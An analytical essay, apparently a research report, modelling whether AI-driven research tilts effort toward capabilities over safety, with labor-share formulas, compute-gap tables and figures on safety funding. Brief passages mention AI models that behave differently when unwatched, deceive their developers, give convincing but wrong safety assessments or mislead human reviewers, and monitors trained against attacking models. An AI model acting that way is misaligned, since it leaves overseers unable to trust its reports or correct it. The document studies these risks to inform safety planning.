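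His argument depends on Anthropic having added the compute. For labor to account for 80% of the combined gain, the company would have had to make less than a third of the increase (in logarithms) given by the formula. This could happen if extra chips were hard to get or had to be taken from paying customers. The fivefold growth in Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use suggests that it did add compute. But that spending includes large training runs, and the company was also adding compute in the earlier period that METR used as its baseline, so only growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration.

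Tadepalli also concludes that the result supports rules restricting compute for research and development. If half of the acceleration needs additional chips, limiting those chips would slow a developer even if its agents kept improving.

### Why safety research may gain more

All of these estimates are for capabilities research, and safety research may depend less on experiment compute. Improving the largest models requires training models, often big ones, whereas much safety research studies models that are already trained. Testing whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests nobody is watching takes access to the model and a moderate number of chips, but many hours to invent the tests and read the results. Threat analysis needs hardly any chips. If safety research mostly lacks labor, cheap AI labor helps it more than it helps capabilities research.

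Nobody has measured the exponents for safety research, but suppose they are 0.8 for labor and 0.2 for compute. Ten times the labor at fixed compute would then speed up safety research by 10^0.8, or about 6.3 times, compared with 3.5 times for capabilities research. Safety research would need only 4.9 times as much labor to speed up 3.5 times. So even if a capabilities team bought twice as much AI labor per researcher, safety research might speed up just as much.

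Spending gives a rough check on the 0.8 figure. When σ is one, a team that chooses the cheapest mix of inputs spends a share of its budget on labor equal to the labor exponent. If Anthropic had 320 safety researchers, as guessed earlier, each would have about $2.2 million of compute a year. If each researcher cost $1 million a year and half of the compute ran agents, human and AI labor together would take about two thirds of the total, which is above Greenblatt's 0.55 but below 0.8. This calculation relies on many guesses. More seriously, a team with few chips spends a large share on labor whatever its research needs, because it can't buy the experiments it would like to run. The same is true of an independent researcher with $35,000 of compute a year.

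Some safety research does need large experiments, such as the search Carlsmith describes for a training method that doesn't produce schemers. Small models might not show the problem at all. Compute would limit this kind of safety research as it limits capabilities research, but safety would have much less of it, and extra labor would help little if σ were well below one.

One of the claims that tsvibt collects suggests that extra labor may also be harder to divide up in safety research. If ten times the labor in safety counts as only four times as much, because the additional researchers repeat each other's work, safety research would speed up by a factor of 4^0.8, or about 3. That is less than the 3.5 for capabilities, even though safety has a much larger exponent.

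Capabilities research may also help safety research by reducing the compute that AI labor requires. When a developer finds a more efficient algorithm, its safety team can run more agents on the same chips. But the capabilities team gets the same benefit, so the discovery by itself doesn't change the balance between them.

### AI researchers on alignment problems

Anthropic has tested AI labor directly on safety research. In one experiment, nine Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap between teacher and student it closes:

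gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

where the best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model could get 80%. A method that recovers half of the gap brings the student to 70%.

The agents recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. In the example, that would be a student that gets 79.4% of the questions right instead of 64.6%. The agents' project, described earlier, cost only $18,000. The scores measure how good the final methods were, so a score four times as high doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the research four times as fast. Two people are also a very small comparison group.

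In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on a wider range of problems, comparing AI researchers with 28 human researchers. The AI researchers mitigated ten target alignment failures, which are specific ways a model behaves contrary to what its developers intend. Comparing them with 28 people is fairer than comparing them with two, because one very good or very bad result affects the average less.

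Problems like these suit AI agents because progress can be measured. Once somebody has named a failure and found situations that trigger it, researchers can count how often it occurs before and after a change to the model. They can also check that the model is still useful, since a model that refuses every request would have few failures. An agent can then test and revise fixes hundreds of times without asking a person whether each idea is good. Agents already make progress on capabilities this way, using benchmark scores. They failed on the open research questions in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, where people had to judge the results.

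A good score on a specific failure does not test the hardest parts of alignment research. Researchers have to notice a failure before they can measure it, and the most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has thought to look for. A fix can also teach a model to behave well in the situations researchers test and badly elsewhere, and it would get the same score as a fix that works everywhere. The threat analysis and strategy that Carlsmith worries about are also hard to score.

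Comparing AI with human researchers also doesn't measure the labor exponent. A developer could estimate it by giving several teams of agents the same safety problem and the same experiment compute, but different numbers of agent-hours. If ten times the hours led to 3.5 times the progress, the exponent would be 0.55, and if they led to 6.3 times the progress, it would be 0.8. The developer would then have to repeat the test on a capabilities problem, using a measure of progress that is comparable across the two fields.

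## Whether AI assistance tilts research toward capabilities

Tests like these would show how much each field gains from the same extra labor. In practice the two fields will get different amounts of it, and whether the difference favors capabilities depends on what "favors" means.

The claim that AI assistance tilts research toward capabilities could mean that capabilities research gains more labor than safety research, that its share of all research labor rises, or that safety research falls further short of the labor it needs. Suppose a developer has 850 capabilities researchers and 150 safety researchers, and adds AI labor equivalent to 4,000 researchers, of which 800 goes to safety. Capabilities gains four times as much labor as safety, but safety's share of all labor rises from 15% to 19%. If making the developer's systems safe takes the labor of 900 researchers, safety research goes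 from 750 researchers short to 50 more than it needs.

Capabilities research starts with more people and more compute, so it will gain more total labor than safety in almost any scenario. In this example, safety would have to get over half of the AI labor to gain more than capabilities. A change in each field's share of total labor matters more than which field gains more, because the ratio between the two fields determines how much safety work exists when capabilities reach a given level.

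### The rule for shares

Suppose human and AI labor add up, so that AI labor worth one researcher counts as one more researcher. Let H be the number of human researchers and A the AI labor, in units of one human researcher. Let h be the safety share of the human researchers and k the safety share of the AI labor. Then

safety share of all labor = (h × H + k × A) / (H + A)

Subtracting h from both sides gives

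safety share of all labor − h = (k − h) × A / (H + A)

The fraction A / (H + A) is AI's share of all research labor, which can't be negative. So AI assistance lowers the safety share of labor exactly when k is below h, that is, when safety has a smaller share of AI labor than of human researchers. The table applies this to 1,000 researchers, 150 of them in safety, with AI labor equivalent to 4,000 more researchers.

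| Safety share of AI labor | Safety labor | Capabilities labor | Safety share of all labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labor | 150 | 850 | 15% |
| 6% | 390 | 4,610 | 7.8% |
| 12% | 630 | 4,370 | 12.6% |
| 20% | 950 | 4,050 | 19% |

AI does 80% of the work in these cases, so safety's share of all labor moves 80% of the way from its share of human labor to its share of AI labor. If AI labor grew tenfold and safety still got 12% of it, safety's share of all labor would be 12.1%, and the number of people in safety would hardly affect the balance. Even when safety gets only 6% of AI labor, it has 2.6 times as much labor as before, but its share falls because capabilities research has 5.4 times as much.

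Human and AI labor may not simply add together, since people still do some tasks that agents can't. The rule still holds as long as having more agents per person helps both fields equally. When k is below h, each safety researcher has fewer agents than each capabilities researcher, so safety's output grows by less. If effective labor in each field is the square root of the product of human and AI labor, for example, the safety share becomes 9.6% in the 6% case, 13.4% in the 12% case and 17.4% in the 20% case. These changes are smaller than those in the table but go in the same directions.

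### Applying the rule to real figures

In one week of July, 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research went to safety, which is the closest published figure to k. There is no published value of h to compare it with.

Turning the 12% into a share of labor also takes an assumption about how useful agents are in each field. If a dollar of agent compute replaces u times as many human hours in safety as in capabilities, then

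k = 0.12 × u / (0.12 × u + 0.88)

If u is one half, perhaps because people discard more of the agents' safety work, k is 6.4%, and if u is 2, k is 21.4%. With 15% of the researchers in safety, the safety share of labor would rise only if a dollar of agent compute produced at least about 30% more useful work in safety than in capabilities.

Classification could also distort the comparison. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted compute as capabilities when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. The headcount would have to follow the same convention. If the company counted the people on a mixed project as safety researchers but their agents' compute as capabilities, h would look high and k low, and the rule would show a tilt caused by the classification.

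The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would help show whether AI assistance tilts research toward capabilities, because they would report how the compute a company uses to run models internally is divided between capabilities and safety. A company could add a headcount with almost no effort. One disclosure wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic expects its own figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down.

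Counting independent safety groups makes a tilt toward capabilities more likely, because these groups have many people but little compute. The earlier guesses were that Anthropic has about 2,650 research staff, 320 of them in safety, and that 1,000 independent researchers work on technical safety. Safety researchers are then 36% of Anthropic's research staff and the independent researchers combined. If AI-driven work uses 30% of Anthropic's research compute, or about $3.6 billion a year, and independent groups spend all of their roughly $35 million on agents, safety has only about 13% of the agent compute. With four companies like Anthropic and the same number of independent researchers, safety would have 20% of the people and 12% of the agent compute. So even if AI assistance leaves the balance inside each developer unchanged, it probably lowers safety's share of labor across the field.

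### If the safety share stays constant

Some people worry that AI-driven research will leave people no time to solve alignment. Others reply that alignment research will keep up if companies keep spending the same share of their resources on it. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still spends 5% when its AI systems can do research as well as people can. Alignment's share of labor doesn't change, and the agents working on alignment become more capable as the systems they have to align do.

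If a 5% share for safety research would have been too little over ten years without AI, it is still too little over one year in which AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast. So if safety's share stays constant, AI assistance has not tilted research toward capabilities, but safety research may still get too little.

Skeptics think companies won't use much AI labor for alignment even though their plans depend on it. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several individual researchers have published plans in which AI systems of roughly human ability help to align their successors. But companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. Any good reason to put most human-level AI on alignment would seem to apply to these researchers today. Competition is also unlikely to ease. When one company first builds human-level AI, a rival will probably be only a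 few months behind, and the leader can say, as companies do now, that it has to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

A company could answer that today's models are far from dangerous, so it should move people and compute to safety later, when the danger is close. This policy is coherent, and even a perfectly altruistic company might follow it. Skeptics object that outsiders can't tell a company that intends to switch from one that never will. They would find the promise easier to believe if companies were already giving up some progress in capabilities for safety.

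The skeptics forecast that companies will divide AI labor between capabilities and safety the way they divide human labor. Taken literally, this means safety's share stays constant, so the forecast doesn't imply that AI assistance favors capabilities. The skeptics and their opponents mostly disagree about whether a small constant share is enough.

Safety research could also receive a smaller share of AI labor than of staff, especially when a rival releases a better model. Researchers partly choose what they work on, and some accept lower pay to work on safety, whereas agents work on whatever their owner assigns them. A manager can also move agents from safety to capabilities in an afternoon, which is much harder to do with a team of people.

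But companies also have commercial reasons to spend more on alignment. A business won't let an agent handle its email if a stranger's message can trick the agent into leaking files. If capabilities stop limiting sales, companies could compete on reliability. However, sales reward companies only for fixing misbehavior that customers notice. A company that funds alignment only where misalignment gets in the way of its products would spend little on the risk that a model behaves well for customers but later deceives its developers.

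If safety research depends less on experiment compute than capabilities research does, 5% of the labor could also produce more than 5% of the progress. But some safety research takes a lot of compute. Anthropic says it needs to build frontier models to do safety research on them. Its interpretability researchers once estimated that finding every feature (a pattern inside a model that represents some concept) in one of its models would take much more compute than training the model had.

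### Which research AI speeds up first

Equal shares of AI labor wouldn't produce equal progress if agents became good at capabilities research years before they became good at safety research. Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two possible worlds. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. In the other, safety research speeds up in 2030, and capabilities research doesn't speed up until 2032 because it depends on compute.

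Suppose each field would make one year of progress per year without AI. In the first world, where agents speed up capabilities research tenfold two years before they do the same for safety research, capabilities research has made 20 years of progress by 2032 and safety research has made two. Even if capabilities research then stopped, safety research would need 1.8 years at the tenfold pace to catch up. In the second world, where the order is reversed, safety research has the 18-year lead. So a two-year difference in when agents become useful could matter more than any plausible difference in the shares.

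Wehner expects most areas of capabilities research to speed up first. He rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings meaning that AI can speed up the work more easily. He combined his own ratings with those of three AI chatbots, giving his own more weight. The table shows each field's average rating, calculated from his figures.

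| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Short of labor more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new ideas | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little to fear from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
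| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research has better feedback, while safety research needs less compute. These two factors have equal weights and nearly cancel out, so the result depends on the other five, and all of those but task length clearly favor capabilities. The weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the two fields equal. Dropping the scheming factor would reduce the gap from 1.24 to about 0.94. The result is therefore fairly robust to changes in any one weight, but the ratings are rough judgments. Wehner spent about a week on the problem and asks readers to take his conclusions lightly.

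Scores vary a lot around the averages. Alignment theory has the lowest score, 4.04, because it depends on new insights that are hard to check. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, has the highest, 7.35. But dangerous-capability evaluations (5.93) and AI control (5.78), the study of how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, score higher than improving pretraining algorithms (5.37).

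Adding up scores also lets good feedback make up for a shortage of compute, which isn't possible if labor and experiment compute are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI labor alone would never speed up a capabilities field tenfold, however clear its feedback. The field's lower rating for compute should then have been treated more as a limit than as one of seven factors.

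A commenter on the post argues that feedback in capabilities research will also get worse. Researchers who improve a model have to measure what it can do, most obviously by running it on difficult tasks. Results come back the same day when the hardest tasks take a few minutes, but each test takes much longer once a model can do most week-long tasks, so researchers have to speed up the tests or find a faster substitute. Pretraining already has a substitute in the model's error at predicting text, and efficiency research avoids the problem because it keeps ability constant. The commenter expects feedback to worsen in other areas of capabilities research, while much of alignment research can continue with short tests.

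That argument depends on short tests being good enough for safety. The most direct test of whether a model is aligned or only pretending would be to give it enough power to take over and see what happens, which nobody can safely do. Alignment researchers have always relied on indirect tests, and it is hard to know how much these tests miss.

The best evidence that some alignment research could be automated early comes from an experiment in which AI agents competed with 28 people to fix known alignment failures. Anthropic reports that the people were experienced researchers with up to eight hours each, and that the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. For deception, the agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the model behaved better in a separate audit with longer conversations. This partly answers the worry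 that agents only learn to pass the test they are given. However, people might have done better with a month instead of eight hours.

The agents dealt successfully with failures that people could already measure, so AI seems likely to first speed up work that has a reliable score. Capabilities research has more of this work than safety research does. Developers can also train models directly on scored work by rewarding successful attempts, which should make agents even better at it.

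This suggests that safety researchers could change the order by making more of their problems measurable. Wehner recommends building models with deliberate flaws for agents to find and repair, and writing detailed research proposals so that agents need fewer new ideas. He also suggests that developers give safety teams each new model a month before capabilities teams. If agents already made safety research ten times as fast, a month's head start would provide ten months of progress at the unassisted pace. The head start would help less if the model were not yet good at safety research, which is when safety researchers would need help most.

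### Cheaper AI labor and the compute gap

Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Safety groups, which have the least money, might seem to benefit most, since they can soon afford what only the richest companies could afford two years earlier.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the performance that a given budget can buy. Small groups benefit from the access effect, but large investors benefit from the performance effect at the same time, so they stay ahead.

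If a capabilities group has ten times the budget of a safety group and both pay the same price for AI labor, the capabilities group gets ten times as much labor both before and after the price falls. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about AI companies, where a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from an improvement.

But when people still do most of the research, a fall in price makes a constant gap in compute matter more. Suppose a capabilities group and a safety group have the same number of human researchers, but the capabilities group has ten times as much compute. The table shows each group's labor per human researcher, counting the human as 1.

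| Price of AI labor | Capabilities group | Safety group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 10 times lower | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 times lower | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times lower | 101 | 11 | 9.2 |

At the starting price, AI labor is too expensive to matter much, and the two groups have almost equal amounts of labor. As the price falls, the ratio of their labor approaches the tenfold ratio of their compute. The safety group ends up with 11 times as much labor as it started with but is much further behind the capabilities group than before. If the price fell 13-fold each year, this change would take less than three years. Benchmark prices may fall faster than the price of useful research, so the change could be slower, but it would be in the same direction.

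Groups with less compute can try to close the gap by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI examines three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation, which means training small models on the output of strong ones. It doubts that inventing methods favors companies with little compute, since testing new methods takes compute and rich companies can hire the best people. Leaders can also copy methods from their rivals. Distillation probably helps most, and might shrink a tenfold gap severalfold, but not close it. A distilled model with 14 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token) scored 69.7% on a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8% for the model it was distilled from, which has 37 billion.

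Safety groups are in a better position than the companies in that comparison because they can rent the same agents as everyone else without building a frontier model. But frontier companies can keep their most powerful models to themselves or choose who may use them, which would leave a safety group with worse agents even if it could afford better ones. Epoch AI also expects companies with more compute to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research. The gap in capabilities could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

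Heim and Pilz describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where extra compute eventually stops helping the leader and the others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now improves them very little. Some safety work has a similar ceiling. Once a team has tested a model for a particular dangerous ability, running the same test a hundred more times adds little. A small group can finish such work once it can afford the compute, however much compute a large company has.

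### Enough safety work instead of equal safety work

Ceilings support a common reply to the whole argument, which is that safety research doesn't have to match capabilities research hour for hour, just as an airline doesn't need as many safety inspectors as pilots. Researchers only need to finish the necessary safety work before capabilities become dangerous.

But AI assistance can still determine whether they do. Suppose building a dangerous system takes 10,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. The next table uses the same staff and AI labor as the table of shares and assumes that progress in each field is proportional to its labor.

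| Safety share of AI labor | Years until the dangerous system | Safety work finished by then, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI labor | 11.8 | 1,765 |
| 6% | 2.2 | 846 |
| 12% | 2.3 | 1,442 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2,346 |

If safety research requires 1,000 researcher-years of work, it succeeds without AI and in the 12% case, although its share of labor falls, but it fails in the 6% case. If it requires 5,000, it fails in every case, and AI assistance only makes the failure come sooner. If it requires 500, it succeeds in every case. AI assistance at a 6% share therefore changes the outcome only if the necessary work is between about 850 and 1,750 researcher-years. People who think alignment is very easy or nearly impossible have little reason to care about the safety share, but it could decide the outcome if the difficulty is somewhere in between.

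Nobody knows how much safety work is necessary. Carlsmith thinks that working out how to build superintelligence safely will plausibly take a huge amount of difficult work, and that it may have to happen very fast. If he is right, the shares of resources that companies give to safety by default probably aren't enough, with or without AI assistance.

A developer can make up for a small safety share by holding back capabilities. Suppose 12% of AI labor goes to safety and the necessary safety work takes 2,000 researcher-years. Safety research is then 558 researcher-years short when the dangerous system is ready to build. If the developer waits, its safety team, whose labor is equivalent to that of 630 researchers, needs almost 11 months to finish. If all of the company's people and agents could switch to safety and were equally good at it, they would need about six weeks.

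*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much time developers have for safety work. With strong international cooperation, they might have ten years. If the US government secured a lead to use for safety, they might have one to three years. A leading company acting alone might spend its lead of two to nine months on safety. In the worst cases, safety depends on a small team inside the company with limited compute. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, a lead of two to nine months would provide 1.7 to 7.5 years of work at the old pace, compared with 100 years for the ten-year plan.

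People who plan for the less favorable cases don't claim that the work would be enough. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes how a developer one to 12 months ahead of its competitors could use limited resources well, but says those resources are insufficient to ensure a high degree of safety. How much work is enough also depends on how much risk people are willing to take. *Ten people on the inside* describes a strict standard that would make the overall risk minimal if every developer followed it, but says developers are unlikely to hold themselves to it under competitive pressure.

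The amount of safety work needed may also grow. The access effect that lets small safety groups use better AI also lets more companies train models with dangerous abilities. A safety method used by one careful developer then has to work for many others, some of them careless.

Finally, safety research is only useful if its results are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks that lack clear criteria for success and are hard for people to supervise. Agents could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't scheming, and a developer might release a misaligned model as a result. Measured in researcher-years, that work would count as progress toward enough safety research, even though the developer would have been safer without it.

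## What outside money for safety compute could buy

Developers decide how much of their own AI labor goes to safety, but philanthropists and governments already fund safety researchers outside the frontier developers, and some of that money now buys compute. Whether outside funding could make up for a developer's small safety share depends on what each dollar buys and how many people can put the money to use.

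### The case for very large grants

People who expect highly capable AI within a few years want to spend on safety faster than the supply of researchers can grow. Some safety researchers therefore want funders to promise $100 million or more to any group that can show it uses AI labor to make progress on safety. They think the promise has to be public, because few groups will plan a project that large if they expect funders to refuse.

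One version of the proposal has three stages. A group first gets about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for compute, to build an automated process for some kind of safety work. The group and the funder agree on a measure of safety, such as the number of distinct, serious flaws the process finds in a model, and plot it against the money spent. If the measure keeps rising with spending, the funder pays another $14 million, then $108 million, of which $100 million goes to running the process at a larger scale. The last two grants could be only a few months apart. If the process doesn't scale, the funder will have spent $5 million instead of $127 million.

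A member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, distinguishes two kinds of automation in the post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas and tests them. The writer thought AI could already run many safety pipelines, but was much more skeptical that the models of the time could automate research.

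Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find inputs that make it misbehave, can grow from following people's instructions into doing research. At first, one model writes attacks on another as people instruct it. Researchers then give the attacking model more of what human experts know. Later, thousands of agents attack continuously, still using methods that people devised. The work becomes research when the agents invent new kinds of attack. Interpretability also has jobs that AI can do by following human methods, such as labeling features inside a model in bulk once people have settled how to judge a label.

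A pipeline suits a very large grant because it can use a lot of compute without much new human thought. One candidate that could turn $1 billion of compute into predictable safety gains is monitoring, in which a second model watches an agent for bad behavior. Researchers can insert artificial failures into records of real agents' work and count how many the monitor catches. They can also train an attacking model against the monitor, so that both improve.

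One objection is that a process will end up raising its measure without making anything safer. Proponents accept that this will happen to some projects and say the funder should then stop paying, but someone has to notice first. At the earlier price of $22.50 per agent-hour, $100 million buys about 4.4 million agent-hours. The last grant leaves $8 million for everything else. Even if all of it went to people checking the work at $150 an hour, they would have about 43 seconds for each agent-hour. So the process is only worth running at that scale if its automatic measure is trustworthy.

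Proponents expect more trouble with conceptual alignment research, where current models seem to settle for any answer instead of looking for a good one. They still think it is worth trying, although many of these grants would probably fail early. They also admit that teaching AI to do well on vaguely defined problems might help capabilities research as much as safety.

### What funders have paid for

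The best-documented government program is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the total had passed £27 million by February 20, 2026, when the institute awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. It planned to open a second round that summer. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients may also get compute and expert advice, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Anthropic promised to donate compute, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute’s Alignment Project To Contribute Compute Resources* (2025), but its announcement gave no amount.

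If the 60 projects shared all £27 million equally, each would get £450,000, or about $600,000. A project that spent a quarter of that on agents could buy about 6,700 agent-hours, a little over three years of full-time work. That is useful to a small team, and many of the projects may not need more, because the program covers fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, where researchers can do a lot without large experiments.

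Philanthropic money has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports total commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These figures cover more kinds of work than the $140 million its technical safety team gave out.

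The 2026 total is larger than the $700 million to $900 million a year that Anthropic's safety compute probably costs. But grants also pay for salaries and offices, and some commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, for example, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to plan for more compute, but its totals don't separate compute from other costs.

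Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is close to what proponents of $100 million grants asked for. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, by Geoffrey Irving's new research group Resolution, describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on the group's hiring and need for compute. Resolution will buy tokens for AI reasoning and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. At $22.50 an hour, the whole $52 million could buy about 2.3 million agent-hours.

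Resolution is more hopeful than most about automating theory. It argues that the best models can now make real progress on theoretical questions, and that theorists have more ways to check a result than people who only try to raise a score. For instance, a computer can verify a formal proof. This partly answers the worry about conceptual research, although a correct proof can still start from assumptions that don't hold for real models.

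Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organizations through *Project Tailwind*. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand one. They can ask for the next grant as soon as the work is going well, much as in the three-stage proposal, though Tailwind doesn't require a plot of results against spending.

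Safety research may also receive other large sums, but nobody has promised a specific amount. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its "AI resilience" program covers model safety, but also protecting young users and defending against biological threats. The rest is for health, jobs and community programs. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $25 billion to similar causes in October 2025 without giving a time frame. In 2024 the foundation gave out only $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

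Anthropic announced on October 18, 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund that it would own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund could donate to nonprofits, give money directly to particular groups of people and respond to AI's effects on jobs. The nonprofits could include safety groups, but Anthropic didn't name safety research as a purpose.

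Safety gets much less donated compute than science does. The Vanguard USA reports that on October 8, 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits and science tools to the Genesis Mission, a US federal program that applies AI to scientific research. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. OpenAI's pledge is about 27 times the $7.5 million it gave the Alignment Project.

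The pledge is probably worth less than it sounds, because the White House didn't explain how the companies valued the credits or when they will deliver them. Credits can also cost the donor much less than their face value. At Anthropic's revenue of about $6.80 per dollar spent serving customers, $150 million in credits might cost it about $22 million to honor, or more if it has to turn away paying customers to free the chips. Even so, the pledge shows that companies will donate compute on a large scale when a government organizes the request. A tenth of the sum, at face value, would buy safety groups about 10.7 million agent-hours.

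### The price of offsetting one developer

Consider again the developer with 1,000 human researchers, 150 of them in safety, and AI labor worth 4,000 more, of which 6% goes to safety. Safety has labor worth 390 researchers, or 7.8% of the total, down from 15% without AI. Suppose outsiders buy AI labor worth X researchers and use all of it for safety. Safety's share returns to 15% when

(390 + X) / (5,000 + X) = 0.15

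which gives X = 360 / 0.85, or about 424 researchers. In general,

X = (h − k) × A / (1 − h)

where h is safety's share of the human researchers, k its share of the developer's AI labor and A the amount of that AI labor. The number of human researchers drops out. Outsiders have to supply about 10.6% of the developer's AI labor, so if the developer's AI labor grew tenfold they would need to supply the equivalent of 4,235 researchers. If the developer gave safety 12% instead of 6%, they would need to supply only 141 at the original scale.

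With the extra 424, safety research would complete about 1,765 researcher-years of work, instead of 846, before the dangerous system in the earlier example arrived. The higher total is as much as it would have completed without AI.

The price depends mainly on how much human work an agent-hour replaces. The table assumes that each researcher works 2,000 hours a year and that an agent-hour costs $22.50. The last column gives the number of full-time people needed to check the work at three minutes per agent-hour, as in the earlier example.

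| Human hours replaced by one agent-hour | Agent-hours a year | Cost of agents a year | People needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 million | $19 million | 21 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 million | $191 million | 212 |
| 0.05 | 17 million | $381 million | 424 |
| 0.02 | 42 million | $953 million | 1,059 |

If each agent-hour replaced one human hour, a single large grant would pay for several years. But Anthropic's experience suggests that an agent-hour replaces much less. Its 30,000 agents would work about 263 million hours a year, while the doubled pace that METR found implies that research labor grew only 2 to 3.5 times. If Anthropic has 2,650 research staff, as guessed earlier, the agents would be doing the work of about 2,650 to 6,600 people, so each agent-hour would replace only 0.02 to 0.05 human hours.

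By this estimate, offsetting one developer would cost roughly $400 million to $950 million a year. Offsetting four would cost $1.5 billion to $3.8 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in total in 2026. At three minutes of checking per agent-hour, people would spend at least as many hours checking as the agents saved, so they would have to check far less of the work than that.

Anthropic's average may be a poor guide to what outside groups could achieve, because its agents also do routine engineering and may sit idle part of the time. The agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision needed only 800 hours to beat two human researchers. Groups that gave agents only problems with clear scores, like that one, would probably pay closer to the figure in the top row. This is the best argument for spending outside money on pipelines first.

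A second estimate of the cost doesn't require guessing what an agent-hour is worth. If outsiders got the same work from a dollar of compute as the developer does, they would need to spend 10.6% of what the developer spends on AI labor. Using the earlier guess of $3.6 billion a year for Anthropic's AI-driven research, that is about $380 million a year. But this is the cost to a company that runs its own model, and if outsiders paid Anthropic's average markup, the same compute would cost them about $2.6 billion.

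### Choosing grants and checking the work

Funders also need people who can tell good projects from bad ones. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a Coefficient Giving employee, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of this money is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, the field's 30 to 60 grantmakers could direct $0.9 billion to $6 billion a year.

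Large compute grants take less of a grantmaker's time per dollar than small grants, because investigating a $100 million project doesn't take a hundred times as long as investigating a $1 million one. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. Its typical grant now needs only one person's approval besides the main investigator's, and it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Smaller funders are still limited by how many applications they can evaluate. The research group FAR.AI has had to restrict its grants to people whom experts nominate for this reason, according to the *FAR.AI Grant Program* page.

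Funding goes out slowly because there are too few grantmakers, and the shortage of capable researchers limits what the money achieves. Coefficient Giving considers talent the most important constraint, and cheap AI labor doesn't remove it. The *automate AI safety work asap* post predicts that as agents take over running projects, human researchers will spend their time writing precise proposals and judging results. They may have to choose among thousands of AI proposals without time to understand each one, and some may come from models trying to mislead them.

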